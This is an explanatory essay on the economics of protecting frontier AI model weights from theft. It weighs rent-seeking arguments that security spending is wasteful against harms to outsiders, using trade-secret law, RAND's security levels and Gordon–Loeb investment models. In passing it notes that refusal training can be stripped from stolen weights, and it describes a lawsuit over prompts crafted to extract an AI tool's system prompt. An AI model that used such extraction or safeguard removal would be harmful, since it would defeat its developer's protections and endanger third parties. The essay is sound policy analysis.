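# Is Security Spending on Frontier AI Model Weights a Social Waste or a Public Good?

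## What are model weights, and what is in dispute about protecting them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers a question by putting it through a very long series of multiplications, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Before training they are more or less random. The developer's computers then work through an enormous quantity of text and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. The finished model's abilities depend on the final values of the weights. The weights are stored as files, which for the most capable models run to terabytes but would still fit on a handful of ordinary hard drives.

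Most developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, keep the weights secret, which costs money. An old economic argument about theft suggests that this spending benefits no one but the developer and is largely a loss to society. People who worry about what someone could do with a stolen model conclude that the spending benefits others too.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

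Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND and the usual reference on the subject, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, and the sums have grown since. In December 2026, HuffPost Greece reported investments of billions of dollars for the most advanced systems in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*.

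Reproducing such a model without stealing it takes computing power, training data and accumulated engineering tricks. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs the model's architecture (the layout into which the numbers fit), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than eleven trillion words of output.

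Stealing weights also differs from stealing a car because the owner still has them afterwards. The developer can keep serving its customers, but it permanently loses its position as the only one who can run the model.

A stolen copy is not necessarily worth the whole training budget to whoever takes it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal blog post, Banerjee doubts that a thief could earn much by selling access to the public, because a thief without OpenAI's hardware and scale could not match its prices. He also thinks that the weights alone would teach a rival little about how to train the next model. He guesses that other states might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but gives reasons to doubt this. One is that developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. If these models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, a stolen frontier model adds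 little to what a buyer could get for free. He sees more value in a model that its developer has not yet released, particularly one that speeds up AI research itself.

### What happens to the safeguards

Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They type into a website or an app, which sends the text to the developer's computers and returns an answer. Hosting the model this way lets the developer put safeguards between the user and the model. Filters check the questions and answers, staff and software watch for suspicious use, and the developer can close accounts. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon.

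Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the developer's filters and monitoring, which run on the developer's machines. Refusal training is stored in the weights, but someone who can train the model further can remove it with little difficulty. Banerjee lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the uses a thief might then make of the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, also raises the concern that a thief could strip the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version at scale.

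The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. If someone gets around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can fix the flaw for every user at once, but the fix does not reach the stolen one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, therefore treats stolen weights as carrying the risks of open-weight models, possibly without the protective steps a developer would take before publishing.

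### Five levels of protection

How well a developer has protected its weights depends on who is trying to take them. The RAND team interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and with their help defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who they are, for example |
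|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups making a low-priority attempt |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | Intelligence services that can run such operations more than 100 times a year |
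| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" most attacks of the kind its level covers, while a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of anyone's reach and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to get there. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of Claude) at or just below SL3 in December 2026. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters did not confirm its report.

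RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged widely. At one end, some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker. At the other, some thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. So a developer that pays for SL4 cannot be sure of getting the protection SL4 is meant to provide.

Besides spending more, a developer has to accept slower and less convenient work from SL4 onwards, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that have these effects. Economists define precaution as anything an owner spends or gives up to make theft less likely, so it includes a month's delay to a research project as well as a guard's wages.

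### What thieves have taken so far

Few leaks of frontier model weights are publicly documented. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. It cites press reports on a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can presumably be true because someone authorized to have a copy can leak it without a break-in.

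No one appears to have confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights since, up to early December 2026. The nearest case is Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins in October 2026. Investigators attributed the first to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. In the second, the intruders reached datasets and "other AI-related data". Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised material. The first group also reached partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

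If those reports are right, criminals have now gained access to model weights in a case the victim acknowledges. But Fireworks gives customers access to open models, which anyone can already download, and the reported losses include no closed frontier model. A customer whose adapted version was taken may have suffered a commercial loss, but the rest of the world is probably in no more danger than before.

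Reports of theft often also include distillation and ordinary spying. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* covers Anthropic's complaint that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, had put more than 16 million exchanges through its Claude models from some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three American agencies issued a warning about six China-based firms in September 2026. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, and RAND includes it among the threats to weights, but the weight files never leave the developer. As an example of spying, The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational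 security lapses for years* describes the October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom federal agents charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge concerns conversations, and the newspaper's account of it does not mention weights.

The shortness of this list is only partly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a state that had stolen a frontier model would have strong reason to keep it secret. The record is decent evidence that no criminal has put a closed frontier model up for download, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an intelligence service has a copy of one.

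### Three terms from economics

The argument over security spending uses three terms that have narrower meanings in economics than in ordinary speech.

A transfer changes who holds wealth without changing the total. If a pickpocket takes a $50 note, the victim is $50 poorer and the pickpocket is $50 richer. The theft is still wrong, even though it destroys no wealth.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. A man who skips the yearly service on his gas boiler saves the fee, but the family upstairs shares the risk of an explosion. When a model is stolen, the people in the family's position are third parties, meaning everyone except the developer and the thief.

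A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less of it for others, and that nobody can be excluded from using. A street lamp, for example, shines as brightly for the tenth passer-by as for the first, and it shines on people who pay no local taxes. Secret model weights don't meet the second condition, because the developer excludes everyone who does not pay. But the safety that comes from keeping them secret may be a public good. If a stolen model would have made it easier to attack hospitals, then preventing the theft makes hospitals safer, including those that have never heard of the developer.

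### One hundred million dollars, counted twice

Suppose that a developer spends $100 million on guarding the weights of a new model, and that the guarding works. A competitor who would otherwise have stolen the model, and with it $300 million of the developer's business, gives up. (The figures are invented.)

The spending was worth it for the developer, but it can look wasteful for society. The theft would have moved $300 million from one company to another, leaving society as a whole about as rich as before. The security money went to engineers, guards and suppliers, so it is not lost, but society loses the other work those people could have done. On this view, society is $100 million worse off, and the only result is that one company rather than another makes the sales.

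The case is different if the thief, or someone who buys the model from him, intends to remove the safeguards and use the model against people unconnected with either company. The business that the theft would move between the companies is still a transfer, but the harm to those people is a net loss, because nobody gains what they lose. If the $100 million spent on security cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by even one percentage point, it would pay for itself on average, and the people it protected would have contributed nothing.

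Both calculations are sound as far as they go, but they differ on how much outsiders stand to lose, if anything. That depends on what a thief could do with the model that he could not do otherwise. Neither calculation shows what protection the money bought. A developer at SL3 can probably keep out a criminal gang but is much less likely to keep out a foreign intelligence service. If the worst harm to outsiders would come from a state stealing the model, spending $100 million to reach SL3 may protect the developer's sales fairly well but outsiders hardly at all.

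## Why have economists called spending against theft a waste?

The argument began as an attempt to explain why monopolies seemed to do so little harm to the economy. Economists started measuring this harm in the 1950s. The economist Gordon Tullock recalls in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003) that two estimates for the United States came to only 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. The usual method counted the sales that a monopolist's high prices prevented but ignored the monopolist's extra profit, because that money only passed from the customers to the firm.

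Tullock thought it was a mistake to ignore monopoly profit, because firms spend money to become monopolists. He imagines a firm that could spend $99 to drive out all its competitors and then earn a monopoly profit of $100. The firm would do it, and its accounts would show a profit of $1. Although the $100 looks like a harmless transfer, the prospect of getting it would lead the firm to spend $99 on something its customers have no use for.

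Tullock included theft in "The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft" because it shows the pattern plainly. A prospective thief invests in stealing, and a prospective victim invests in not being robbed. Economists now call this kind of spending rent-seeking. A referee at the *American Economic Review* advised him to cut the part on theft. Three journals rejected the article, two because they thought it was wrong and one because it considered the ideas well known. The journal that accepted it in 1967 added the word "Theft" to the title. *The Cost of Transfers* (1971) extended the point to government redistribution and war. Wherever people expect a transfer, some will spend money to get it and others to prevent it.

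### What a burglary uses up

The cash a burglar takes is a transfer, like the pickpocket's $50 note. But the burglar also spends time watching the house, buys a crowbar and gives up whatever he could have earned that week. Householders who expect burglars pay for locks and alarms, which also use up the locksmith's time. Better locks lead some burglars to buy better tools, and householders then pay for even better locks.

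In *Crime*, an encyclopedia entry, the American economist David Friedman estimates how much society might lose from theft. People keep taking up theft until the next recruit would do about as well washing dishes. That last thief spends time and effort worth about as much as what he steals, so he gains almost nothing to offset the victim's loss. On this reasoning, a $10 theft costs society about $10, even though the money only changed hands. Friedman adds that the true figure would be lower if some thieves are much better at stealing than at anything else, since they keep a real gain, and higher once locks and guard dogs are counted.

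An example with invented figures shows how the spending adds up. A householder owns a ring worth $1,000, and a burglar's afternoon is worth $50. Each row of the table assumes that nothing happens after the step it describes.

| Latest move | Householder has spent | Burglar has spent | Who has the ring | Total used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked, burglar walks in | $0 | $50 | Burglar | $50 |
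| Householder fits a $150 lock, burglar stays away | $150 | $0 | Householder | $150 |
| Burglar buys $200 of tools and breaks in | $150 | $250 | Burglar | $400 |
| Householder adds a $300 alarm before the break-in, burglar gives up | $450 | $200 | Householder | $650 |

Neither of them acts foolishly, since at every step the next purchase costs less than the ring is worth. Yet by the last row there has been no theft, the ring is where it started, and the two have used up $650 of work and materials deciding who should have it. The final column does not include the ring's $1,000 value because the ring exists either way.

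Letting the burglar take the ring would be cheapest, at $50, but no householder who could stop him would agree to that. Suppose that police and courts could deter him for $60 a house. The householder would need no lock or alarm, the burglar would not buy tools, and society would be $590 better off than in the last row. The economists who call locks a waste are comparing them with a cheaper way to deter thieves, not recommending unlocked doors. Friedman concludes that theft should be illegal and that the state should pay to enforce the law, but only up to a point, since spending $100 to prevent a $10 theft is worse than the theft.

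The example also shows that some locks save resources. If the householder had fitted the lock and the alarm at the start, where the burglar could see them, the burglar would not have bought his tools, and the total would have been $450 instead of $650. That saving is real if the burglar then looks for honest work, but not if he tries the house next door. The argument therefore doesn't show that all private security is a waste.

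### When the stolen thing is information

The owner of a stolen manufacturing process, like the owner of stolen weights, can keep using it, and people other than the thief may gain from the theft. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a secret process earns a firm an extra $10 million. A competitor steals the process and undercuts the firm, which loses that $10 million. The competitor makes $4 million and customers save $7 million, so society as a whole is $1 million better off.

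But the firm had to pay to invent the process. If it had expected to lose the secret so quickly, it might not have bothered, and customers would have saved nothing. Stealing information can therefore do some good now and some harm later, and it is hard to say in general which is larger.

*Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, a 1991 article by David Friedman, William Landes and Richard Posner, applied the economics of theft to this harder case. It defines a trade secret as a piece of information, such as a customer list, a business plan or a manufacturing process, that has commercial value and that a firm wants to hide from its competitors. The law protects a trade secret less than it protects a house or a patent. A firm has no claim against a competitor who learns its secret through an accidental leak, invents the same thing independently, or reverse engineers the product by taking it apart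 to see how it works. It can sue only if someone got the secret by a wrongful act, such as breaking in or persuading an employee to break a promise of confidentiality. A competitor may therefore train an equally good AI model from scratch but may not pay an engineer to steal the weights.

Friedman and colleagues explain where the law draws the line mainly by the defences that different kinds of spying provoke. Every firm that produces information also uses other firms' information, so firms in general would want some copying to be legal. But they would want the law to forbid copying that forces everyone into expensive countermeasures. If courts did not enforce employees' promises of secrecy, employers might split each job among more people so that each knew little, or hire relatives who were less competent but more loyal. These measures would be a continuing cost to the firm even if no one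 ever spied on it.

They set out the firm's problem in a short model. The firm loses L if a competitor gets the secret. There is a probability p that this happens through theft or another wrongful act, and a probability q that it happens through an accidental leak or reverse engineering. The firm spends x on preventing the wrongful kind of loss and y on preventing the lawful kind. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

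(p + q − pq)L + x + y

The part in brackets is the chance that the secret gets out by either route or both. The firm raises x until the last dollar spent saves only one dollar of expected loss, and does the same with y. Lowering p helps only if the secret would not have got out the other way, so the value of stopping thieves depends on q. If L is $10 million, a measure that cuts the chance of theft by ten percentage points is worth $800,000 to the firm when q is 20 percent and $300,000 when q is 70 percent.

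Suppose now that the law punishes theft but allows reverse engineering, as American law does. Friedman and colleagues expect x, the spending against theft, to fall for two reasons. The threat of punishment already deters some thieves, so a further lock achieves less, and a secret that competitors may well work out for themselves is less worth guarding against theft. They expect y to rise, because the law doesn't help the firm there and because a secret that thieves rarely take is more worth protecting from other kinds of loss. The firm spends less on guards and puts some of the savings into making its products hard to take apart. They do not claim that total spending must fall.

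These economists have a separate reason for punishing theft. To avoid using accidentally leaked information, a competitor would have to check the origin of everything it heard, and it is much cheaper for the owner to be careful. But a thief can avoid stealing by doing nothing, which saves him money. In DuPont v. Christopher, a competitor had hired a pilot to photograph an unfinished chemical plant. A ruling against that kind of spying saves the competitor the cost of an aeroplane and the owner the cost of a temporary roof.

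L also needs careful interpretation, because it is the owner's loss, and competitors and customers may gain part of it. Friedman and colleagues therefore do not treat a fall in the firm's total as a clear gain for society. They say that the competition a thief brings is good for society, but that the weaker incentive to invent offsets this at least in part. If the two effects cancelled exactly, they say, the theft of a secret could be analysed like any other theft. They do not show that the effects cancel, and they call their whole analysis tentative and speculative.

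Their argument implies that firms in Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, which then had weaker trade-secret law than the United States, ought to have adapted in ways that cost more. They recommend looking into this but offer no data. In *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (2008), the American law professor Mark Lemley cites Hideo Nakoshi, who wrote about Japan's first trade-secret statute. Nakoshi suggested that the country had long managed without one because lifetime employment and norms of trust removed many of the problems. Whether that counts as a costly adaptation is debatable, but it does suggest that weak legal protection doesn't necessarily lead firms to spend heavily on physical security.

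Lemley agrees that without legal protection, firms in some industries would invest too much in secrecy. He concludes that trade-secret law makes firms less secretive, because an inventor who can sue is able to show an idea to a possible buyer. Without the right to sue, the inventor would have to rely on walls and contracts.

In *An Economic Analysis of Trade-Secret Protection in Buyer-Seller Relationships*, Stefan Bechtold and Felix Höffler find that sellers overspend on prying and buyers on hiding, even though they are not competitors. In their model, the buyer knows how good her alternatives are and the seller does not. As a result, some deals that would have benefited both fail, and in the deals that go through, the buyer keeps money the seller could have charged her. Suppose the failed deals are worth $2 million and the buyer keeps $5 million in the others. The seller would pay up to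 $7 million to learn how good her alternatives are, though society would gain only $2 million from the discovery, and she would pay up to $5 million to hide them. Bechtold and Höffler find that some penalty for prying is always worthwhile, but raising it further may help or hurt, since a seller who knows less makes worse offers.

### How much precaution the courts require

A firm that made no reasonable effort to keep a trade secret loses the right to sue over it, whereas a burglar can be prosecuted even if the householder forgot to lock the door. Requiring firms to spend on secrecy seems strange if the purpose of trade-secret law is to save them from spending too much on it. In *How the Law Responds to Self-Help* (2004), Douglas Lichtman treats legal remedies and private defences as substitutes and asks why trade-secret law requires both.

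The best-known answer is again from Richard Posner, a federal judge as well as an economist of law. In February 1991 he wrote the appeal court's opinion in *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated*. Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and sold spare parts for them. Its drawings showing how to make the parts were valuable because Rockwell believed nobody could work out the manufacturing method from the part itself. A smaller competitor, DEV, had hired two former Rockwell employees, one of whom Rockwell had fired after a guard caught him taking drawings out of the plant. When Rockwell sued, 100 of its drawings turned up in DEV's possession. DEV said it had got them lawfully from customers or suppliers, but could not show which ones.

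Rockwell kept the original drawings in a vault, checked identification and made its 200 engineers sign confidentiality agreements. But it also let engineers and outside machine shops make copies, and it did not ask for them back. Even shops that had bid for work and lost could keep the drawings. Tens of thousands of copies were in circulation, and the trial judge decided that Rockwell had been too careless to have any trade secrets.

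Posner and his two colleagues reversed that decision and sent the case back. He wrote that precautions matter mostly as evidence. A competitor who has a well-guarded secret probably got it by doing something wrong. If the owner spends almost nothing on guarding a secret, it can't be worth much, and courts need not bear the cost of protecting it. Precautions also affect the remedy, because an owner who has let a secret become public should not collect damages from someone who could have had it for free.

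None of these reasons requires the owner to take every possible precaution. Posner noted that security has indirect as well as direct costs. If Rockwell had banned copying, a team of engineers would have had to share a single drawing, and the outside shops could hardly have made the parts. He concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security" and that a jury should decide whether more protection would have been worth its cost. He also warned that if the law protected only owners who took "extravagant, productivity-impairing measures", firms would have less reason to invent.

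Other courts have applied a similar rule. Lemley summarises it as requiring some precautions but not completely effective ones, and Bechtold and Höffler add that owners need not guard against methods of spying that nobody could have foreseen or detected. An AI developer could therefore probably keep its right to sue with protection well short of SL5, the level meant to withstand the top operations of the most capable states. The "reasonable measures" test establishes whether an owner deserves a court's help, not how much security would be best for anyone else. Posner had no reason to consider that second question, since nobody outside the printing business was affected.

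Some American lawyers now worry that the test is becoming more demanding. The law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges discusses the problem in Chambers' *Will AI Upend IP?* (2026), a guide to trade-secret cases in Massachusetts. Its main example is a suit by OpenEvidence, which runs an AI tool for medical professionals and patients. OpenEvidence accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, of typing in questions designed to make the tool reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that govern how it answers. The suit ended after another company bought Pathway, so no court decided whether this was theft or something closer to reverse engineering.

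The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires owners to take "reasonable measures" to protect their secrets, and the firm's lawyers think that confidentiality agreements and passwords may stop being enough. Courts may come to expect AI companies to test their own models against such attacks, record what users ask and restrict who can log in. The lawyers can imagine an "arms race" in which owners must keep improving their defences, and fear that "over-investment in protective measures" would leave less for creating the information.

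This is Tullock's complaint again, except that the law would now be pushing the spending up. In the model of Friedman and colleagues, the law saves money because the threat of a lawsuit replaces some of the locks. If owners must match the latest attack before they can sue, much of that saving disappears. But the lawyers present this requirement only as a possibility and give no figures. They also note that recent appeal decisions in the region still depend on ordinary questions, such as whether a contract limited what the other side could do with the information. A system prompt is also much more exposed than model weights, because the model has to use it while talking to strangers.

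### What the argument takes for granted

The conclusion that spending against theft is largely a social loss depends on four conditions. The economists who reached it stated some of these conditions and seem to have assumed the others.

1. The theft harms no outsider. This is an assumption. In his own account of the argument, Tullock counts what the thief and the victim spend. Friedman, Landes and Posner do bring in outsiders, but only as competitors and customers who gain from the leak.
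2. The theft is mostly a transfer. The authors state this one. David Friedman starts from a stolen $10 that makes one person richer and another poorer by the same amount. For trade secrets, the three authors say that the ordinary analysis applies if the gain from competition and the loss of incentive cancel out.
3. The law can deter thieves more cheaply than locks can. The authors state and partly defend this. Friedman and colleagues admit that public and private spending could in theory rise together but think it unlikely, and David Friedman notes that economists disagree about how well punishment deters. What they leave unsaid is that the thief must be someone a court can punish, which a foreign intelligence service usually is not.
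4. Something else takes care of the incentive to create. For a stolen ring the question hardly comes up. For secrets, Friedman and colleagues raise it openly and then set it aside by supposing that it balances the gain from competition. Posner, in Rockwell, brings it back as a reason for keeping the required precautions modest.

Nobody defended the first condition because Rockwell's drawings showed how to make spare parts for newspaper presses, which posed no danger to outsiders, whoever made them. If a theft could harm outsiders, (p + q − pq)L + x + y leaves out their losses, and a firm that minimizes that sum may still spend too little on security.

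## How much security is optimal when a leak also harms outsiders?

The model of Friedman, Landes and Posner covered two ways of losing a secret, one of them lawful. To bring in outsiders, it is enough to look at theft. Suppose that a developer spends an amount s on security, and that p(s) is the chance that someone steals the weights anyway. The more the developer spends, the smaller that chance is. Four more quantities describe the consequences of a theft:

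- L is what the developer loses, mostly profit.
- G is what the thief gains.
- B is what outsiders gain, for example through lower prices or access to a model they could not otherwise use.
- H is what outsiders lose when someone uses the stolen model to harm them.

The same person can appear in both B and H.

A developer that cares only about its own money chooses s to make this sum as small as possible:

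s + p(s)L

Someone who counts everybody's gains and losses would minimise a different sum:

s + p(s)(L − G − B + H)

The part in brackets is the net social loss from a theft. Gains have a minus sign because they reduce it.

As in the trade-secret model, each sum is smallest when the last dollar spent saves one dollar of expected loss. For the developer, this means −p′(s)L = 1, where p′(s) is the change in the chance of theft when spending rises slightly. Economists call the resulting amount the private optimum. The social optimum meets the same condition with the bracket in place of L. The same security equipment is available at the same price in both calculations, so the answers differ only because the losses differ, and a larger loss justifies more spending. The developer therefore spends too little if L − G − B + H is greater than L, which simplifies to

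H > G + B

If H is smaller than G + B, the developer spends too much. The developer's own loss, L, does not affect this condition because society counts it in full, just as the developer does. A developer with a larger business to protect will spend more, but we cannot tell from this alone whether it spends too much.

The view that security is a waste holds when L = G and H = B = 0. The bracket is then zero, so even one dollar of security is too much, but the developer still spends because it would lose L in a leak.

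### Should the thief's gain count?

Some people would give no weight to what a thief gains. G then drops out, and the developer spends too little whenever H exceeds B. But the view that security spending is a waste depends on counting G. If the pickpocket's $50 gain does not count, the theft makes society $50 poorer, and the victim was right to buy a money belt. Likewise, if G is left out and H and B are both zero, the developer spends the socially optimal amount.

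It may be reasonable to count some thieves' gains and not others. A competitor who uses stolen weights to run an ordinary chatbot earns money much as an honest competitor would, and economists who study trade secrets have usually counted gains of that kind. It is harder to justify counting the income of someone who uses the weights for extortion. Governments also tend to put their own citizens first, so if the thief is a foreign state, the developer's government would probably ignore G and might also ignore the benefits and harms to people abroad.

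### A worked example

Suppose p(s) = 0.4e^(−0.01s), with all amounts in millions of dollars. The chance of theft is 40 percent if the developer spends nothing, and each further million cuts the remaining chance by about 1 percent. Let L = 1,000, G = 600 and B = 200. The thief gains less than the developer loses because, as Banerjee argues, a thief would struggle to match the developer's prices. All these figures are invented.

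The developer's condition is 0.004 × 1,000 × e^(−0.01s) = 1, which gives s = 100 ln 4, or about 139, and lowers the chance of theft to 0.10. The optimal s for society is 100 ln(0.004 × net social loss), or zero if that is negative. The table shows the results for five values of H.

| Harm to outsiders (H) | Net social loss from a theft | Social optimum | Chance of theft at the optimum | Total social cost at the optimum | Total social cost if the developer spends 139 |
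|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 0.40 | 80 | 159 |
| 300 | 500 | 69 | 0.20 | 169 | 189 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 139 | 0.10 | 239 | 239 |
| 2,000 | 2,200 | 217 | 0.05 | 317 | 359 |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 371 | 0.01 | 471 | 1,159 |

The developer spends 139 in every row because its calculation leaves out H. At H = 300, this is twice the social optimum, even though a theft would harm outsiders. At H = 800, which is G + B, the developer's spending happens to equal the social optimum. At H = 10,000, the social optimum is more than two and a half times what the developer spends.

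Spending too little on security can cost society far more than spending too much. At H = 300, spending too much costs 19 million dollars, and a developer that spends 139 million can't waste more than that. At H = 10,000, spending too little costs 688 million. Someone unsure which row is right therefore has a reason to lean towards more security, unless the high values of H are very unlikely.

Optimal spending also rises much more slowly than the harm. Each tenfold increase in the net social loss adds about 230 million to optimal spending, because each additional million cuts the remaining chance of a leak by the same percentage, so the reduction shrinks as spending rises. This result depends on the shape of p(s), which is also invented.

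### Gordon and Loeb's model

The developer's sum is a version of a model from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which calculates how much an ordinary company should spend to protect information such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The model uses the loss λ from a breach, the probability t that someone attempts one, and the vulnerability v, which is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company adds no security. L is λ times t, so the expected loss without further security is vL.

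The company then spends z, and the probability that an attempt succeeds falls to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about this function:

1. If the information is already perfectly safe, it stays safe.
2. If the company spends nothing, the probability stays at v.
3. Each extra dollar reduces the probability, but by less than the dollar before, and enough dollars can bring it as close to zero as the company likes.

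The company chooses z to maximise [v − S(z, v)]L − z, the expected loss that security prevents minus its cost. Gordon and Loeb study two families of functions, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz+1), where α and β measure how effectively spending reduces the chance of a breach. The p(s) in the example belongs to the second family, with v = 0.4 and an attempt certain to occur.

They prove in general that a larger loss calls for more security, so we can compare the private and social optimum by comparing L with the bracket. They also find that the most vulnerable information is not always the most worth protecting. With the second family of functions, a loss of $400,000 and α = 0.00001, the company should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1, because the information is already safe enough, or above about 0.7, because a modest budget would hardly help.

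Counting outsiders' losses widens the range of vulnerability over which spending is justified. If those losses made the total loss ten times as large, the same formula would justify some spending at vulnerabilities from about 0.5 percent to about 97 percent. So a company may sensibly give up on a secret that society would want it to keep trying to protect.

### The 37 percent rule

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both families of functions, the company should never spend more than 1/e (about 37 percent) of its expected loss on security, and should usually spend much less.

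The worked example shows where the ceiling comes from. Let x be the expected loss that the first dollar of security prevents. For the developer, x = 0.004 × 1,000 = 4 dollars. Optimal spending is 100 ln x, and the expected loss without security is 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, or 100x. The developer should therefore spend ln x / x of the expected loss, here 35 percent. This share reaches its ceiling of 1/e when x = e. Security is barely worth its price when x is smaller than e, while at larger values, spending a small part of the expected loss buys most of the security worth having. For society at H = 10,000, the share is only 9 percent.

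The ceiling depends on the shape of S(z, v), which nobody has measured for model weights. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* reports that later work proved the ceiling for every S(z, v) that is log-convex in z. Log-convex means that the percentage by which an extra dollar reduces the remaining probability of a leak never rises as spending grows. In the example this percentage stays constant, which just meets the condition, so the ceiling applies.

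Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent limit fails if security works best when it is nearly complete. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a function in which a fixed budget removes the threat altogether and the last dollars cut the remaining chance of a breach by the largest percentages. Optimal spending can then approach 50 percent of the expected loss, or almost 100 percent if one technical smoothness condition is dropped. This may be closer to the position of an AI developer facing a patient spy. If the spy needs only one unguarded copy of the weights, guarding nine copies out of ten achieves little until the tenth is guarded too. Willemson also points out that there is no reason to think any of Gordon and Loeb's functions describes a real system.

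### Adding outsiders to the model

In 2015, Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou added externalities to the model by splitting the loss from a breach into the part that falls on the company and the part that falls on others. They left the rest of the model unchanged. A company that ignores the harm to others underinvests. The 37 percent rule still applies, but to the combined loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later summary of the model, accordingly presents the socially optimal investment as at most 37 percent of the total expected loss.

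The ceiling therefore rises by 37 percent of the expected harm to others, but the best budget may rise by much less. In the example, the ceiling for the developer alone is 147 and the optimum is 139. With H = 10,000 and no gains to anyone else, the ceiling rises to about 1,619, while the optimum rises only to 378. The rule excludes very few budgets when outsiders have a great deal to lose.

The 2015 version has no G and no B. Outsiders can only lose, so the company always spends too little if they lose anything. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) cites it for the claim that companies invest less than is socially desirable. Leaving out gains is reasonable for a stolen customer list, since the public gains little from the theft, but for a stolen AI model it omits much of what is disputed. At H = 300, the social optimum is 165 if only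 losses count, 148 if outsiders' gains count but the thief's do not, and 69 if everything counts. The developer spends 139 in each case, which is too little by the first two measures and too much by the third.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also uses a formula with the same shape as Gordon and Loeb's first family, in this case to describe how extra safety training reduces accidents. One company provides an AI model to several competing firms, which bear the losses when it gives bad advice. The provider benefits from safer training only through the fees it negotiates with them, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. If a provider may spend too little even when its own paying customers benefit, their fees are less likely to fund protection for outsiders. However, Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risks and concerns safety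 training rather than stolen weights.

### When the developer also chooses how exposed to be

So far the developer has chosen only how much to spend on security. It could also reduce the risk by keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, or not building the most dangerous model.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, studies a similar choice for a firm that uses AI, such as a bank or a hospital. The firm decides how widely to deploy AI systems (α) and how much to spend on defence (d). The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), a formula from Tullock's work on contests. The damage also grows with deployment, because an attacker can do more harm by taking over a system that reaches further into the firm. Choi supposes that for every dollar the firm loses in a breach, outsiders lose e dollars. (This e is unrelated to the number in the 37 percent rule.)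 A planner who counts everyone's losses would behave like a firm whose breaches cost 1 + e times as much.

Choi's illustration for financial services sets e = 1, so outsiders lose as much as the firm. The firm chooses a deployment of 1.84 and a defence of 1.07, in units that have no meaning outside the model. Putting the same numbers into his formula for the planner lowers deployment to 0.53 and defence to 0.65. The planner spends about twice as much on defence per unit deployed but less in total, because there is much less to defend. A regulator who could limit deployment but not control defence would cut deployment further, to 0.26.

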